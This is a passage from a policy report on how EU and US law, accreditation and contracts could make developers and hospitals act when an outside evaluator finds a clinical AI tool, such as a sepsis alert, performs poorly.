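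From August 2028, Article 20 of the AI Act will add a parallel duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act. The developer will have to tell deployers where applicable and, if the system presents a risk, investigate the cause with the hospital that reported it. This should change little in practice for medical devices. For these products, incident reports under the AI Act will cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to health will still be reported under device law. *Chapter IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's monitoring rules, confirms that developers may include the AI monitoring in their existing device plans. The Commission's power to limit duties that overlap with device law covers Article 20 but not the hospital's duty to suspend use under Article 26.

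### The authority

The authority that supervises medical devices will normally also supervise their compliance with AI requirements, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. In Finland, this authority is Fimea. The developer must give the authority full access to its documentation and its training, validation and test data where the authority needs them. The authority can also obtain the source code if it needs it to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough. It can investigate much further than a university group with one hospital's records.

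Under Article 79 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails to comply, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not act in time, the authority provisionally bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country and reports the measure to the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate measures in their own markets. If any of them objects, the Commission decides.

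The device regulation has a similar procedure of its own, in Articles 94 and 95.

| Step | AI Act | Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the evaluation | Sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk | Reason to believe, from any information, that the device may present an unacceptable risk or does not comply |
| Finding needed for an order | The system does not comply with the Act | The device presents an unacceptable risk |
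| Who receives the order | Any operator, including the hospital | The manufacturer and other companies in the supply chain |
| Deadline | At most 15 working days | A reasonable period that the authority sets |
| If the operator does nothing | Ban, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The same |
| Time for others to object | Three months | Two months |

The differences matter because a sepsis alert will probably go through the device procedure. Under Article 74(4), the procedures in Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act do not apply where device law already has procedures with the same aim and equivalent protection. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, imply that product authorities cannot use the AI Act's procedures at all, but the equivalence condition leaves some doubt. An authority that wanted to give an order to a hospital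 could argue that the device procedure isn't equivalent, because it was built for companies that make and supply devices and does not cover the hospitals that use them.

If that argument fails, the authority can act on the alert only through its suppliers. It can order the developer to recall the software, and the developer can disable it remotely or send an update, but the authority can't order the hospital to stop using it. Neither procedure sets a deadline for the evaluation, which is likely to be the slowest step because it requires obtaining patient records and agreeing on a definition of sepsis.

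The rules differ for tools that aren't sold as medical devices. If an emergency triage tool isn't a medical device, no device procedure displaces the AI Act, so an Article 79 order could go straight to the hospital. A hospital that builds its own sepsis alert has no Article 26 duty, because its tool is not high-risk. But the device regulation lets member states inspect hospitals that make their own devices and restrict the use of any specific type of these devices, so a state has more direct power over a hospital-built alert than over a purchased one.

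### A system that complies but is still dangerous

Developers choose their own accuracy thresholds under the AI Act, so a system can meet every requirement and still perform poorly. If the developer had set its threshold at 0.60 and stated 0.63 in the instructions, the evaluator's result of 0.63 would match the documents. Authorities could not then issue an order under Article 79, because that requires a finding of non-compliance.

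Under Article 82, if an authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it is compliant but still poses a risk, it must require the operator to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk (European Commission, *Article 82*). The operator must correct every copy it has made available in the EU. The authority may set the deadline, and the 15-day limit does not apply. The Commission then reviews the measure, decides whether it was justified and may propose others.

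Article 82 is the most useful provision in the Act for an evaluator whose pass mark is stricter than the developer's, because it separates whether a system is safe enough from whether it is consistent with what the developer promised. It is weaker than Article 79 in one respect. As Perez points out, Article 79 requires every member state to restrict a non-compliant system once the Commission upholds a measure against it, but Article 82 contains no such requirement for a compliant system. A sepsis alert could therefore be unavailable in one member state and still on sale in another.

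For medical devices, equivalent device procedures apply instead of Article 82, just as they do for Article 79. This makes little difference, because the device procedure already depends on whether a device poses an unacceptable risk.

### Complaints

Anyone with grounds to think somebody has infringed the AI Act may complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. A university group, a patient or a rival company could do so without showing that the alert had harmed them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't oblige it to open a case. An evaluator who thinks a compliant system is dangerous has no infringement to complain about. The device rules give outside reports more room, because the authority may start an evaluation from any information, and member states must encourage clinicians and patients to report suspected serious incidents.

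An evaluator can't force an inquiry, but under both laws the authority "shall" evaluate a product once it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk. ONC, by contrast, may decline a direct review of certified software for any reason. If a European authority received a detailed report of missed sepsis cases and did nothing, a patient or evaluator could try to challenge the inaction in a national court. National law determines whether the court would hear an evaluator who had suffered no harm.

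A complainant cannot bypass a reluctant national authority by going to the Commission's AI Office. The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, but it excluded products covered by medical device law. The device authority would therefore still supervise a sepsis alert built on a company's own language model. Even for the systems it does supervise, the AI Office can choose whether to act on a complaint.

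### Fines

Developers and deployers that breach their duties for high-risk systems can both be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million. For a private hospital with revenue of €300 million, 3% is only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. A start-up with a turnover of €8 million could owe at most €240,000. Giving false or misleading information to an authority or notified body can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

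These are maximums, and member states write the detailed rules. When setting a fine, the authority must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what the operator did to reduce the harm. An evaluator's dated letter would be useful evidence on both points.

Public hospitals may escape fines altogether, because Article 99(8) of the AI Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). An exemption is arguably reasonable because a fine would take money from patient care and return it to the state that funds the hospital. But it would also mean that public hospitals could not be fined for breaching the duty to suspend use, which is the most important duty here. A state that exempted them would have to rely on the warnings and other non-monetary measures that the Act also allows. The device regulation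 sets no EU-wide ceiling on fines and leaves penalties to national law.

### What applies now

Most of the duties that bind developers and authorities are already in force, while the hospital's duty to suspend is not.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies to a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, withdraw or recall an unsafe device; report serious incidents | Developer | Now, under the device regulation |
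| Evaluate a suspect device and order action | Authority | Now, under the device regulation |
| Evaluate and order under Article 79 | Authority | Since 2 August 2026, but with few AI Act requirements to enforce before 2028 |
| Correct, disable or recall under Article 20 | Developer | From 2 August 2028 |
| Oversee, monitor and suspend under Article 26 | Hospital | From 2 August 2028 |

The last two rows apply only to new or significantly changed designs. The European Union's exemption for older systems covers their "operators", including the hospitals that use them. A private hospital with an older alert may therefore never have an Article 26 duty to suspend it, though a public hospital may have one from August 2030.

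This exemption discourages developers from substantially redesigning a weak old alert, because doing so after August 2028 brings the alert under the full AI Act. The device rules apply either way, so the developer of a clearly unsafe product would still have to act. The exemption matters more for a mediocre product, where nobody can prove that the risk is unacceptable.

Until 2028, hospitals depend mainly on national law. Germany's device law, for example, forbids hospitals from operating devices with defects that could endanger patients. A hospital there could already have a legal reason to switch off a failing alert if poor accuracy counts as a defect.

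In May 2016, when the United Kingdom was still in the EU, its medical device regulator, the MHRA, investigated SystmOne, a record system that many family doctors used. SystmOne had been calculating wrong scores for some patients with QRISK2, a formula fitted to patient records that predicts the risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Its developer, TPP, corrected the software, and doctors had to review the affected patients.

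That case was easier than a failing sepsis alert would be. QRISK2 had a published formula, so anyone could compare the score on the screen with the correct one, and TPP had no reason to defend the difference. A sepsis alert may be calculating exactly the score its developer intended, in which case the dispute is about whether that score is good enough.

### The route and the four conditions

EU law on systems in use meets the third of the four conditions for a binding verdict, that some party has a duty to act, better than it meets the others. The developer must correct an unsafe product, the authority must evaluate a suspect one and, from 2028, the hospital must suspend its use of a risky one. US certification gives hospitals no comparable duty.

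The consequences are uneven. A developer can lose access to the EU market and pay a large fine. A private hospital can also be fined, while a public one may get a warning.

The first two conditions, a recognised evaluator and a fixed standard, are largely missing. An outside evaluator has the same standing as any other complainant, and only the authority's own evaluation can lead to an order. The standard is a risk beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable", and nobody has defined how many missed sepsis cases would exceed it. The closest thing to a fixed figure is the accuracy the developer claimed. An evaluator therefore has the best chance of forcing action when a product performs well below the accuracy claimed in its instructions, and a much weaker chance when the developer claimed low accuracy and the product achieves it.

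## Whether either framework can make an organisation act on a failing verdict

Bellibatlu and colleagues said only that their own tests cannot mandate enforcement. It is tempting to go further and claim that no legal framework can make an organisation act on a failing verdict either. That claim rests on five premises:

1. An evaluator has only the authority that the law gives it, and neither framework lets an outside evaluator give orders.
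2. Both frameworks put most of their duties on developers, but the hospital is the one that has to stop using the tool.
3. Officials choose whether to enforce those duties.
4. A sanction puts a price on disobedience but doesn't switch anything off.
5. The hospital and its clinicians decide whether to use a tool on a patient.

Therefore neither US certification nor EU law can make an organisation act on a failing verdict.

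All five premises hold for US certification, but some of them don't show that these two frameworks are unusually weak, because most law depends on officials' discretion and on penalties. Speed limits affect how fast people drive, even though police choose which speeding drivers to stop and a fine can't physically slow a car. The argument depends much more on the claims that the duties fall on developers and that hospitals are free to decide. Legislators can change both, and in the EU they have begun to do so.

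### What EU law can already force

If a notified body refuses to certify a sepsis alert, the developer cannot lawfully sell it in the EU, and paying a fee or fine does not change that. Unless a notified body later certifies the alert, it stays out of hospitals without anyone having to follow up the refusal. A hospital's purchasing staff can also ask for the certificate before they sign a contract. However, the notified body makes the decision, and the outside evaluator's verdict is only evidence that it considers.

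The hospital's duty to suspend a risky system, under Article 26 of the AI Act, is a more direct counterexample. From August 2028, it will limit the hospital's freedom to decide, even without an order from an official. But somebody at the hospital will still have to read the evaluator's report, accept that it describes a risk and have the alert turned off. If nobody does, the alert will keep running, even though the hospital is breaking the law.

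A national authority can also ban a device or order a recall. If the developer responds by disabling the software remotely, the alert stops whether or not the hospital agrees. But officials have to give the order, and someone at the developer has to carry it out.

### Two readings of the claim

The law can forbid an organisation to use a failing tool, as the duty to suspend and the power to recall both show. The claim is therefore false if it means that the law can never do this. A hospital might disobey, but the prohibition would still apply.

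The claim could also mean that a verdict does nothing until a person with authority acts on it. The three counterexamples don't refute this reading, because each needs a certifier, a hospital manager or an official to make a decision. A developer could program a record system to automatically disable any alert whose latest verdict was a fail, but someone with authority would still have to require this first and decide whose verdicts counted.

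Legislators can choose what happens when nobody acts. A new alert stays off the EU market until a notified body approves it, so delay or indifference keeps it out. Once a hospital has installed the alert, it keeps running unless someone intervenes. The developer's certificate expires, but neither framework puts an expiry date on the hospital's use of a copy it already has. Before a sale, an outside verdict therefore depends much less on other people's help than it does afterwards.

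### How rarely evaluators can act on their findings

Governments seldom give this authority to the people who do the testing, at least for general-purpose AI (models, such as large language models, that can do many kinds of task). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil. It excludes the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had at least one provision on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it.

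| Provisions on evaluation and verification | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 136 |
| In binding law | 6 |
| In binding law, and requiring somebody to carry out an evaluation | 4 |
| In binding law, and requiring it of the company that built the model | 2 |
| Providing for self-assessment | 90 |
| Allowing for an independent third party | 30 |

(A provision can offer both self-assessment and an independent test, so the last two rows overlap.)

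The two provisions that bind the model's builder are in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's framework law on AI. Most of the 136 provisions name a type of test without saying what counts as passing it, and HTI-1 left the same gap for sepsis alerts.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make companies change them. Schwab and colleagues conclude that outside the EU these bodies lack authority rather than capability. That supports the surviving reading of the claim. The AI Office is evidence against the other reading, since a legislature can evidently give an evaluator powers if it wants to.

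These counts are weak evidence about sepsis alerts. The EU's medical device rules would not have met the survey's test for inclusion because they do not single out general-purpose AI. Yet the binding evaluation of clinical AI takes place under those rules. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, took the texts as they stood on 30 July 2026, and warn readers not to generalise from the sample. They usually counted each section of a document as one provision, so a long, detailed guide adds more to the total than a short law. New South Wales alone accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 provisions.

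They also coded only what the texts require, not how people respond. A Japanese expert told them that companies and agencies that receive ministry guidance take it to mean "obey". If so, some of the 130 non-binding provisions may influence behaviour more than a binding rule that nobody enforces.

### A simple model of the hospital's choice

A person with authority over a sepsis alert can still decide to leave it on. Suppose that a hospital weighs only costs. Each year it gains a benefit *B* from keeping the alert. With probability *p*, the authority discovers that the hospital is unlawfully running a risky system and imposes a fine *F*. The hospital also expects to pay an average of *L* a year to patients whom the alert has harmed. It switches the alert off when

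*p* × *F* + *L* > *B*.

In an example set after August 2028, a private hospital in the EU has received a failing verdict on an alert and has a duty to suspend its use. All the numbers are illustrative. Keeping the alert saves the hospital €150,000 a year, which it would otherwise spend on a replacement or on nurses screening patients by hand. The fine would be €2 million, far below the €15 million maximum. Expected liability is €40,000, for instance a 2% chance of paying €2 million to a harmed patient.

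| | Low chance of detection (2%) | High chance of detection (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine | €40,000 | €400,000 |
| Expected liability | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Total expected cost | €80,000 | €440,000 |
| Benefit of continuing | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Leave the alert on | Switch it off |

The hospital changes its decision when the chance of detection reaches 5.5%. If the chance stayed at 2%, the fine would have to exceed €5.5 million to have the same effect. With the maximum fine of €15 million, a chance of about 0.7% would be enough. A regulator could therefore make up for rare inspections with very large fines, though it might hesitate to fine a hospital that much over a single alert.

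If a member state exempts a public hospital from fines, the hospital faces only the €40,000 in expected liability, so in this model it leaves the alert on no matter how likely detection is. Similarly, the US certification programme has no penalty for running an inaccurate alert, so only liability could change an American hospital's decision.

The benefit of continuing can include money from the developer. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, an investigation by the news outlet STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms. It is unclear whether a hospital that later switched a model off would have lost any of this money. If a hospital had to keep an alert running to earn $1 million in a year, the payment would outweigh even the €440,000 in the right-hand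 column.

In this model, a hospital that cared only about money would prefer not to test the alert. With a low chance of detection, it comes out €70,000 ahead by leaving the alert on. But suppose it runs its own test, gets a poor result, and knows that an inspector would probably find the report, which raises the chance of detection to 20%. Its cheapest choice is then to switch the alert off, and it loses the €70,000 as well as the cost of the test.

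Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. Nearly all could describe how models fail or deteriorate, but few of their institutions had organised ways of finding out when this happened. Owens and colleagues call this strategic ignorance, and point out that institutions can sometimes escape liability for harms they say they never knew about. The interviews are good evidence that people know about the problem and leave it unattended, but weaker evidence about motive, since a hospital short of statisticians would look much the same from outside. Either way, a letter from an outside evaluator makes ignorance harder to claim, and this may be the most useful thing a verdict without legal force can do.

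The model leaves out professional duty, reputation and how hospitals make decisions. A chief medical officer who believes that an alert is delaying treatment will probably switch it off whatever the expected fine, because doctors have a duty to their patients. A newspaper story about missed sepsis cases could harm a hospital more than any regulator would. Concern for reputation can also lead a hospital to keep a tool running, and several of the experts in Owens and colleagues' study talked about institutions' fear of being "left behind" in AI. Decisions in a hospital are also divided among several people, and the nurse who answers the false alarms, the technician who controls the settings and the finance director who would pay the fine may never discuss the alert with one another.

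### How many hospitals test their models

The American Hospital Association, a trade body, surveys US hospitals about their technology every year. A Health Affairs study of the 2023 responses found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to Healthcare Dive. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins did more of this testing, as did those that belonged to a larger system or built their own models.

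Testing became more common within a year. In the 2024 survey, which used roughly the same measures as the earlier one, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 57% had tested most or all for bias. Including hospitals that had tested only a few models raises the figures to 82% and 74%. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, so only about 3% said that nobody had. About half of hospitals responded, typically through their chief information officer, who had some reason to give a flattering account.

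Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* similarly reports that 92% of the 25 health-system executives surveyed said their organisations evaluate outside companies' AI before using it. Their methods ranged from formal test cases to small pilots, so two hospitals that both evaluated a tool may have learned very different things about it.

What happens after launch is less clear. In the 2024 survey, 79% of hospitals said they evaluated or monitored at least some models in use. But Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured programme for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals. Both findings can be true because "monitoring" covers a wide range of practices. One chief medical informatics officer told them that his or her centre had previously checked nothing, so it began by asking staff to check each model at least once a year. Another expert recalled a hospital laboratory system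 that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) also contrasts thorough review at the start with doubtful checks 18 months later.

The national survey does not cover what hospitals do after a poor result, which is the important question for a binding verdict. The AHA (2026) questionnaire asks whether a hospital routinely uses an algorithm to detect sepsis, what share of its models it has evaluated, and who is accountable for evaluating them, but not whether it has ever restricted or switched off a model because of the results. Adding that question would fill the gap. The potential sample is large, since 1,622 hospitals reported using AI to predict inpatients' risks in the 2025 survey, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

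### Who can switch a tool off

In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Having more evaluators may help catch problems, but when four groups share the job, each can reasonably expect another to act. Being accountable for evaluating a tool is also different from having the power to stop it.

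Researchers interviewed 17 people at 13 academic medical centres in 2022 and 2023 and found three approaches to governing predictive models, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*. One of the researchers told Tradeoffs (2025), a health-policy news organisation, that at one end of the range a standing committee reviewed every tool that used machine learning. The centres were well-funded teaching hospitals, and a small rural hospital is unlikely to have such a committee.

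Even a committee that reviews everything may only be able to advise. At Valley Health System in New Jersey, developers complete a detailed questionnaire and an internal task force issues a risk assessment with recommendations. The system's chief medical information officer told Becker's Hospital Review (*How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*) that this respects "the independent authority of clinicians" to choose products. The arrangement is reasonable because clinicians know their patients and answer for their care, but it can leave a tool in use after a failing assessment, as the premise about hospitals and clinicians predicts. The AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) takes a firmer line, advising that "governance that can't say no isn't governance".

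*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) draws on a workshop and discussions with health systems, developers and regulators. It finds that clear accountability for each tool is "often lacking in practice". It recommends that hospitals name the person accountable for final safety decisions about a tool before it goes live, and set in advance the results that would trigger action. Where possible, the people who oversee the tool should not be those who installed it. Hospitals should also plan how to pause the tool and what staff will do while it is off.

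Duke Health, where Economou works, already does part of this. Each AI tool there has a clinical owner and a model owner, and when staff report a safety problem that may involve AI, a clinical reviewer from the governance programme joins the investigation. At a hospital organised this way, an evaluator has someone to send a failing verdict to. Joyce and colleagues give no figures on whether such hospitals switch off more bad tools, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

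### What hospitals did after poor results

Few cases of hospitals switching off clinical AI have been published, and the accounts usually come from the hospitals' own executives. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, Baptist Health South Florida describes dropping a tool that guided patients to the right kind of care. In 90% of cases, the tool had suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable options were available. Fewer than 100 patients a month were using it, so the hospital lost very little by dropping it. In the cost model, *B* was close to zero, so no fine was needed to make the hospital act.

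John Muir Health in California, by contrast, kept some AI pilots that had run into unexpected results, poor adoption or disappointing outcomes, because the developers were still improving the products in response to its feedback. That is reasonable for a pilot, where the purpose is to learn, but it would be harder to defend for a tool in full use, because patients would bear the risk while the developer worked on it.

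The University of Michigan has acted on its sepsis alert at least twice, and its own published study does not appear to have been the immediate reason either time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. This was more than a year before the study's failing result was published. The hospital acted on complaints from the nurses who had to deal with the false alarms, without anyone having compared a measurement with a threshold.

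Michigan later turned the alerts back on, even though its own researchers had produced the best-known evidence against the model. Wong and colleagues state that all four health systems in their study, including Michigan, used the first version for live alerts until the second replaced it. Their data on the second version at Michigan begin in November 2024, more than three years after the university's researchers published the AUROC of 0.63.

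The hospitals may have had good reasons to keep the first version. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently side by side, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. Staff had built routines around the alerts, and a mediocre alert may be better than suddenly having none. Measured against the same definition of sepsis, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, so a hospital near the top of that range had a fair case for keeping it.

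All four gave up the first version when they had a better one to replace it. A replacement lowers the benefit of keeping the old tool, which has the same effect in the cost model as a larger fine. But Michigan's alerts switched to the second version only about two years after Epic released it, and many other organisations took longer.

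## Other duties and arrangements that could force action on a verdict

When ONC repealed its disclosure requirements, it left the safety of algorithms to the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule. The FDA can regulate developers but has little power over hospitals. The nondiscrimination rule binds hospitals, but only where a tool may treat groups of patients unequally.

### Which decision support the FDA reviews

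In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that exemption. The guidance, which replaced a 2022 version, does not bind anyone, but it tells developers when the agency is likely to leave them alone. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the statute has four criteria. Software escapes review only if it meets all of them:

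1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

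The 2026 version is more lenient about the third criterion, which software used to fail if it gave one recommendation instead of a list. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

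The fourth criterion is harder for clinical AI to meet, because a nurse cannot easily check the reasoning of a model fitted to thousands of records. National Law Review advises developers to expect device oversight if their software hides its logic or issues time-critical directives. In an FDA example cited in Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a tool that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can escape review, but it becomes a device if it adds unvalidated inputs or predicts imminent events.

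A sepsis alert predicts something imminent and calls for a quick response, so it appears to count as a medical device. The FDA's 2022 guidance gives software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of one. The agency has been less consistent in practice. In April 2024 it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis, after reviewing the evidence for it, but for years it let hundreds of hospitals run the first Epic model without any such review.

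If a product is a medical device, an outside verdict can lead the FDA to act against its developer. The FDA can refuse to authorise the product. If it later finds a reasonable probability that the product would cause death or serious harm, it can order the developer to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it.

The FDA goes no further because Congress left the practice of medicine to the states, which license doctors. Section 1006 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. A Massachusetts centre gave disabled residents electric shocks to stop them injuring themselves, and the FDA banned the shock devices for that purpose while allowing them for others. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that banning a single use interfered with medical practice under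 section 1006. Congress changed the law in December 2022 so that the agency can ban a device for particular uses, but the FDA has banned devices only a few times.

An evaluator cannot force the FDA to use any of these powers. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

### The duty to find and reduce bias

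Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including almost every US hospital. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term includes even paper flowcharts used for triage. Unlike HTI-1, the regulation therefore applies equally whether a hospital's sepsis alert came with the record system, came from another company or was built in-house.

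The regulation, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, gives hospitals two continuing duties. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of the protected characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each such tool. Age is one of the characteristics, so a sepsis model that uses the patient's age is covered.

A published verdict can matter here even if nobody sends it to the hospital. When the health department judges a hospital's efforts, it may consider whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, which could include reading medical journals and asking developers for information, according to National Law Review. A hospital with such a process should have found a prominent study reporting bias. The duties apply to hospitals of every size, though Epstein Becker Green's *HHS Extends the Antidiscrimination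 Provisions of the Affordable Care Act* notes that a hospital's resources affect what counts as reasonable. The department did not prescribe specific remedies, so a hospital might respond to a failing verdict by training its staff and continuing to use the tool.

The rule concerns unequal treatment, so it does not cover a tool that performs equally badly for everyone. Suppose one sepsis alert catches 33% of cases in every racial group, and another catches 70% of cases among white patients and 50% among Black patients. Only the second alert raises a problem under Section 1557, even though it catches more cases in both groups.

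Hospitals had to comply with the two duties by 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology wrote that, by then, changed priorities and a reorganisation had made the department's enforcement plans less clear. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

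A change to a related law may weaken Section 1557. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact when it unintentionally harms one group more than another, which is how bias in clinical AI nearly always arises. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, from LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But it also quotes the president's 2025 order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", so officials are unlikely to pursue a hospital under Section 1557 for unintended bias.

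HHS, the health department, says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. An evaluator's finding of unequal accuracy is such a disparity, but it would rarely be enough to prove intent. Under Supreme Court precedent, intent means acting because of a harmful effect on a group, and a hospital that keeps a biased alert to save money is acting in spite of that effect. The two duties in section 92.210 don't mention intent, so a hospital that makes no effort to look for bias still breaks the regulation.

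The department enforces Section 1557 in other areas. In September 2026, for example, HHS (2026) announced that Duke's medical school had violated it in admissions. But it is hard to find a case in which the department has penalised a hospital over a clinical algorithm. The department chooses which complaints to pursue and usually seeks a voluntary settlement before threatening a hospital's federal funding. Hospitals will also soon have less information to help them comply. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had promoted the office's source attributes partly as a way to help meet these nondiscrimination requirements.

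### Accreditation and Medicare's conditions of participation

Medicare's conditions of participation, which a hospital must meet to be paid at all, are a far stronger incentive than the 2.4-point rate cut tied to certified software. Most hospitals show that they comply by being accredited by a Medicare-approved private body, usually the Joint Commission. State inspectors also visit hospitals for Medicare and investigate complaints.

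The conditions require a hospital to run a quality programme that tracks adverse events and corrects their causes, and they make the governing body responsible for it. They do not mention AI or set a minimum accuracy for sepsis alerts. An evaluator could complain to state inspectors that a hospital had ignored a failing verdict, but the inspectors would have to find that this amounted to a failure of the quality programme as a whole.

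In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in health care. Its seven elements include a governance structure, risk and bias assessment, ongoing quality monitoring, and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary, and the two organisations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. URAC, a smaller accreditor, has also introduced an AI accreditation, with separate tracks for developers and for organisations that use AI. These schemes mostly assess how an organisation manages its tools. A hospital could satisfy them even if its committee read every failing verdict and voted to keep the tool, and losing a voluntary certificate would not affect its Medicare payments.

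The Joint Commission could turn the guidance into an accreditation standard, but its record suggests that hospitals would rarely lose accreditation for violating it. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* found that about 350 hospitals had kept their accreditation in 2014 while violating Medicare's requirements, and that the commission had revoked accreditation in fewer than 1% of such cases. Accreditors tend to ask for corrections instead, which may be the right response when the alternative is closing a town's only hospital.

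Medicare behaves similarly. It can end a hospital's participation within 23 days if patients are in immediate jeopardy, and normally allows 90 days for other serious failures. In 2018 it threatened to remove Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee after a nurse overrode the safeguard on an automated medicine cabinet and gave a patient a fatal dose of the wrong drug. Medicare accepted Vanderbilt's plan of correction and continued its payments. The threat did lead the hospital to make changes, but inspectors can rarely trace a particular death to an inaccurate sepsis alert.

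American hospitals have been forced to abandon a clinical formula before. Doctors estimate kidney function with an equation fitted to patient data, and the widely used 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Patients could start accumulating time on the kidney transplant waiting list once their estimate fell to 20. For a Black patient, the multiplier raised a result of 18 to 20.9, so the patient had to wait to start accumulating time. In 2021 a task force of two kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. The following year the national transplant network, to which every transplant hospital must belong, forbade its members to use race-based estimates for listing. It then required them to correct the waiting times of affected patients, and by March 2024 they had done so for more than 14,000.

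In that case, an outside judgment became binding on hospitals within about a year. The circumstances were favourable, since the network already controlled access to donated kidneys, could publicly declare a hospital not in good standing, and had a replacement equation ready. No comparable body controls access to anything a hospital needs to treat sepsis. Medicare comes closest, and it could add a condition of participation on clinical AI by regulation.

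### Contracts and the WISeR pilot

Hospitals don't have to wait for a regulator. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 source attributes in their purchase contracts, and to ask for them again with every model update. They could go further and require a passing verdict. A contract for a sepsis alert might contain these terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | A university group that both sides name in the contract and the hospital pays |
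| Standard | AUROC of at least 0.76 on the hospital's last 12 months of records, under the surveillance definition of sepsis |
| Duty after a fail | The hospital switches the alert off, and the developer has 60 days to correct it |
| Consequence | Fees stop, and the hospital may cancel without penalty |

Between these two parties, the contract would meet all four conditions for a binding verdict without any change in the law. But either party can excuse the other from complying. If the hospital prefers to keep the alert running after a failing verdict, the developer won't object, and patients generally cannot enforce a contract they did not sign.

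Small hospitals may not get such terms. In *JAMA* in 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described contracts in which health-record software companies disclaimed liability for errors, even those their own products had caused. A large hospital group has more bargaining power, and smaller hospitals could gain some by buying jointly.

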